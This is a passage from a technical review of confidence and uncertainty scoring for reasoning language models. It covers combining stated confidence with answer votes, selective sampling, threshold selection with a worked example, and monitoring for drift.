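Del and colleagues provide the most useful evidence for closed services because their methods need only the text of the answers. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in the humanities and other fields. Each model answered every question ten times and gave a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer. The researchers then repeatedly drew one to eight of these responses to see how the scores improved with more samples.

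Their combined score is

score = ½ × (vote share) + ½ × (average stated confidence)

The average includes only the traces that gave the winning answer. Suppose two traces both answer 408, with stated confidences of 90 and 70. The vote share is 1 and the average confidence is 0.8, so the score is 0.9. If one trace answers 408 with a confidence of 90 and the other answers 398 with a confidence of 60, the winner is chosen at random. If 408 is chosen, the score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9, or 0.7.

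The table gives average AUROC over the three models.

| Subject area | Stated confidence, 1 trace | Stated confidence, 8 traces | Votes, 8 traces | Both, 2 traces | Both, 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with the vote over two traces did better on average than using either signal alone over eight, and used a quarter of the tokens. Going from one trace with stated confidence to two traces with both signals added 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other areas. Six more traces then added 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere.

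The mathematics result is less secure than the average suggests. The two-trace combination beat eight stated confidences by 0.078 on AIME, which has only 60 questions, but by just 0.006 on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro and 0.002 on GSM8K, which are both larger tests. Its lead over eight votes is much more secure, at 0.079 on MMLU-Pro mathematics and 0.070 on GSM8K. The combination beat both eight-trace scores on 14 of the 17 tasks. Eight votes did better on AIME and law, and eight stated confidences did slightly better on GPQA-Diamond.

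Del and colleagues attribute the gain from combining to the low correlation between the two signals. They measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two scores put the questions in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was lowest in mathematics and with few samples, where combining helped most. It rose as they added samples, which fits the smaller gains at larger sample counts.

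Tie-breaking is a simpler mechanism that probably contributes. With two traces, the vote share is either 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie at the top, and the stated confidence ranks them. This would also explain why almost any weighting gave nearly the same AUROC as long as neither signal had a weight of zero, since even a tiny weight breaks ties. Operators can therefore use equal weights without fitting them.

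The wording of the confidence request mattered more. In mathematics, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.732 when the prompt simply asked for a number and 0.694 when it asked the model to reflect on its certainty. The main experiments used the reflective wording, so they may understate how well stated confidence works in mathematics. When the model reread its finished mathematics trace and judged it, the AUROC was between 0.676 and 0.738, depending on the instructions. Generating a second trace is a better use of the extra computation that rereading requires.

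These results come from reasoning models answering exam questions, and stated confidence can be a much weaker signal elsewhere. On Matta and colleagues' short factual questions, stated confidence ranked answers far worse than agreement did. Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An operator should therefore test stated confidence and agreement separately before averaging them.

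### Sampling more only when the first trace looks doubtful

Many questions don't need even a second trace. If r is the share of questions that get the full set of K traces, the average number of tokens per question is

T + r × (K − 1) × T

With T = 4,000, K = 8 and r = 0.4, this is 15,200, less than half of the 32,000 needed to sample eight traces every time. It is hard to tell from a single trace which 40 percent of questions need the extra samples.

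Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Sample*, trained a small neural network to make this choice on multiple-choice questions. Their method works as follows:

1. Let the model write one complete trace, and split it into sentences.
2. After each sentence, compute the average log-probability of each answer option, as if the model were to write that option next. Rescale these values into probabilities that add up to 1.
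3. Describe each sentence with 32 numbers. Twelve of them track the confidence, the token entropy and the length so far. The other 20 describe the wording, such as the number of hedges, digits and words shared with the question.
4. Feed the sequence to the network, which outputs the probability that the final answer is right.
5. Accept the answer if this probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise, sample more traces, up to ten, and stop once the vote reaches a consensus.

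In step 2, four options with average log-probabilities of −0.2, −1.6, −2.3 and −2.3 would get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.08. This step makes the method similar to the prefix probes. It generates no text, but the model must score every option after every sentence.

The method used 71.7 percent fewer tokens than sampling ten traces for every question, and its accuracy was 0.41 percentage points lower. The fairer comparison is with dynamic voting, which samples traces one by one and stops at a consensus without examining the first trace. Compared with dynamic voting, the method used 36.6 percent fewer tokens and was 0.31 points less accurate. By these figures, dynamic voting alone saves about 55 percent of the tokens, so roughly three quarters of the 71.7 percent saving comes from stopping the vote early, which needs no trained network and no access to the model's internals.

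Xiong and colleagues trained each model's network only on medical exam questions, then applied it to three other datasets, adjusting only the threshold. For GPT-OSS-20B, the chosen thresholds were 0.65 and 0.60 on the two medical datasets, 0.80 on general exam questions and 0.20 on mathematics, so an output of 0.5 was enough to accept a mathematics answer but not a medical one. The network's ranking of answers transferred to the new datasets, but the same output did not mean the same thing on each.

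In an ablation that used only the wording features, which don't require token probabilities, the system averaged 911 tokens per question, compared with 805 for the full feature set, and accuracy was almost the same. Even this version needs an open model, because closed services don't return the full reasoning text. Savings were smaller for small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose reasoning traces gave noisier signals.

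On some models, a plain classifier on token probabilities can also identify questions that don't need repeated sampling. The one Thoria and colleagues tested could safely skip it for 30 percent of questions with Gemma4-31B, but only about 20 percent with two Qwen models. The scheme by Zhou and colleagues decides earlier, from the first 1,000 tokens, but it starts with at least 32 traces and so suits a much larger budget.

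### Joining token confidence with agreement

An operator who already has several traces and their token probabilities can combine the two at no further cost. CoCoA, the hybrid method that Hobelsberger and colleagues included in their comparison, multiplies them:

uncertainty = −log p(y) × (average disagreement between y and the other samples)

Here y is the returned answer and p(y) is its probability. Disagreement runs from 0 for samples that mean the same as y to 1 for samples that have nothing in common with it. Suppose three of seven other samples disagree completely with y and the other four mean the same, so the average disagreement is 0.43. If p(y) is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.69 × 0.43, or 0.30. If p(y) is 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.05.

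A product is high only when both signals indicate doubt. This is useful when an answer's probability is low only because it could be worded in two ways, since samples with the same meaning lower the product. But the product can't detect an error that all seven samples repeat, because the disagreement is then 0 and so is the product, however improbable the answer's tokens were. The problem is slightly smaller for free-text answers, since a similarity model rarely rates two different sentences as identical.

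An average doesn't have this weakness. Unanimous answers all have the same vote share, so the average ranks them by the other signal. The same is true of a classifier fitted on both signals, such as the one by Thoria and colleagues or the combination of TrAC with votes, although fitting requires graded answers. An average or a fitted score is therefore safer than a product when unanimous errors are the main worry.

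### Matching the method to the task

The table assumes a model that already reasons before it answers. "Text only" means the closed services, and "open" means a model whose token probabilities, full trace and prefixes are available.

| Access | Budget | Type of answer | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 trace | Any | Abstain | Stated confidence from a plain request, compared with trace length |
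| Text only | 2 traces | Number or option | Abstain or send to a person | Average of vote share and stated confidence |
| Text only | 5 to 10 traces | Number or option | Pick among answers | Majority vote |
| Text only | About 10 traces | Free text | Abstain or send to a person | Share of samples that mean the same as the answer |
| Open | 1 trace | Number | Abstain or send to a person | Re-elicitation with a token profile |
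| Open | 1 trace, more if doubtful | Option | Pick among answers | Selective sampling |
| Open | 32 traces or more | Number or option | Pick among answers | Vote weighted by confidence late in the trace |
| Open | Less than 1 full trace | Number or option | Stop early | Confidence of forced answers, with a tested threshold |

The choice of method depends on how the score will be used. A score that mostly measures a question's difficulty is enough for deciding when to abstain or send the question to a person, but not for choosing among answers to the same question, where it is hard to do better than a vote. A signal that works well for deciding when to stop may also be poor at predicting whether the answer is right.

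Most methods for open models need graded answers, either to fit a classifier or to set a threshold. With fewer than a hundred graded answers, a plain vote or the two-trace average is more sensible. None of the methods in the table reliably detects a false claim that the model repeats confidently in every trace. If such errors would do serious harm, part of the budget should go to a second model from another developer or to checks against an outside source.

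### Setting a threshold and watching for drift

To use a score, someone must choose a threshold above which the system returns an answer. The thresholds from Xiong and colleagues ranged from 0.20 to 0.80 for one model, so a published value is no substitute for local data. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect questions from the system's real work, and have someone establish the right answers.
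2. Run the system exactly as users will, with the same model version, prompt, reasoning effort and number of traces.
3. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among the answers that the system returns.
4. Fix a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
5. Test the thresholds from the strictest down, as Dong and colleagues test stopping rules, but count errors among the returned answers instead of lost questions. Use the last threshold that passes before the first failure.

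Suppose an operator has 500 graded questions, uses the two-trace score and accepts an error rate of 5 percent. The counts in this example are invented. A threshold passes if the probability in the last column is at most 0.05.

| Threshold | Answers returned | Wrong | Error rate | Probability of so few errors at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.018 |
| 0.90 | 260 | 6 | 2.3% | 0.023 |
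| 0.80 | 350 | 14 | 4.0% | 0.24 |
| None | 500 | 75 | 15.0% | not tested |

The operator should choose 0.90. The observed error rate of 4 percent at 0.80 is below the limit, but a system with a true error rate of 5 percent would produce 14 or fewer errors about a quarter of the time. With this score, both thresholds require the two traces to agree, since traces that disagree can score at most 0.75. A threshold of 0.90 also requires an average stated confidence of at least 80, while 0.80 requires at least 60.

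The choice leaves 240 of the 500 questions for people to answer. If the staff can handle only 150, the operator has to accept a weaker guarantee, find a better score or grade more questions. The 0.80 threshold would pass with about 2,000 graded questions if its error rate stayed at 4 percent.

Xiong and colleagues used a looser rule. On 500 questions per dataset, they chose the threshold that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the best value. Half a point is only two or three questions out of 500, so chance can easily decide which threshold is chosen. This is tolerable when a poor threshold only wastes some tokens, but not when the threshold determines which wrong answers reach users.

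The test holds only while new questions resemble the graded ones and the system stays the same. The easiest warning sign to track is the share of answers above the threshold, which is 52 percent in the example and needs no grading. Over 1,000 questions a week, chance would rarely move this share by more than about three points, so a shift to 45 percent means the questions or the model's behaviour have changed. But the share can stay level while the model starts giving wrong answers with high confidence on a new topic.

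To catch that, someone has to keep grading a random sample of the returned answers. If the true error rate is 2.3 percent, a weekly sample of 100 will contain seven or more errors in fewer than 1 percent of weeks, so seven is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. That threshold has an 88 percent chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent in the first week, but only a 23 percent chance each week of detecting a rise to 5 percent, so the operator should also add up the errors over a month or more.

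A new model or prompt requires a new threshold, even if no alarm has gone off. Different default settings can require one too. According to Anthropic, a request that doesn't specify the reasoning effort runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Fable 5.2, and this difference can change the length of the traces as well as the answers. A provider can also withdraw the data that a score depends on, as the Gemini users discovered. If a score is missing, the system should treat it as low and send the question to a person.
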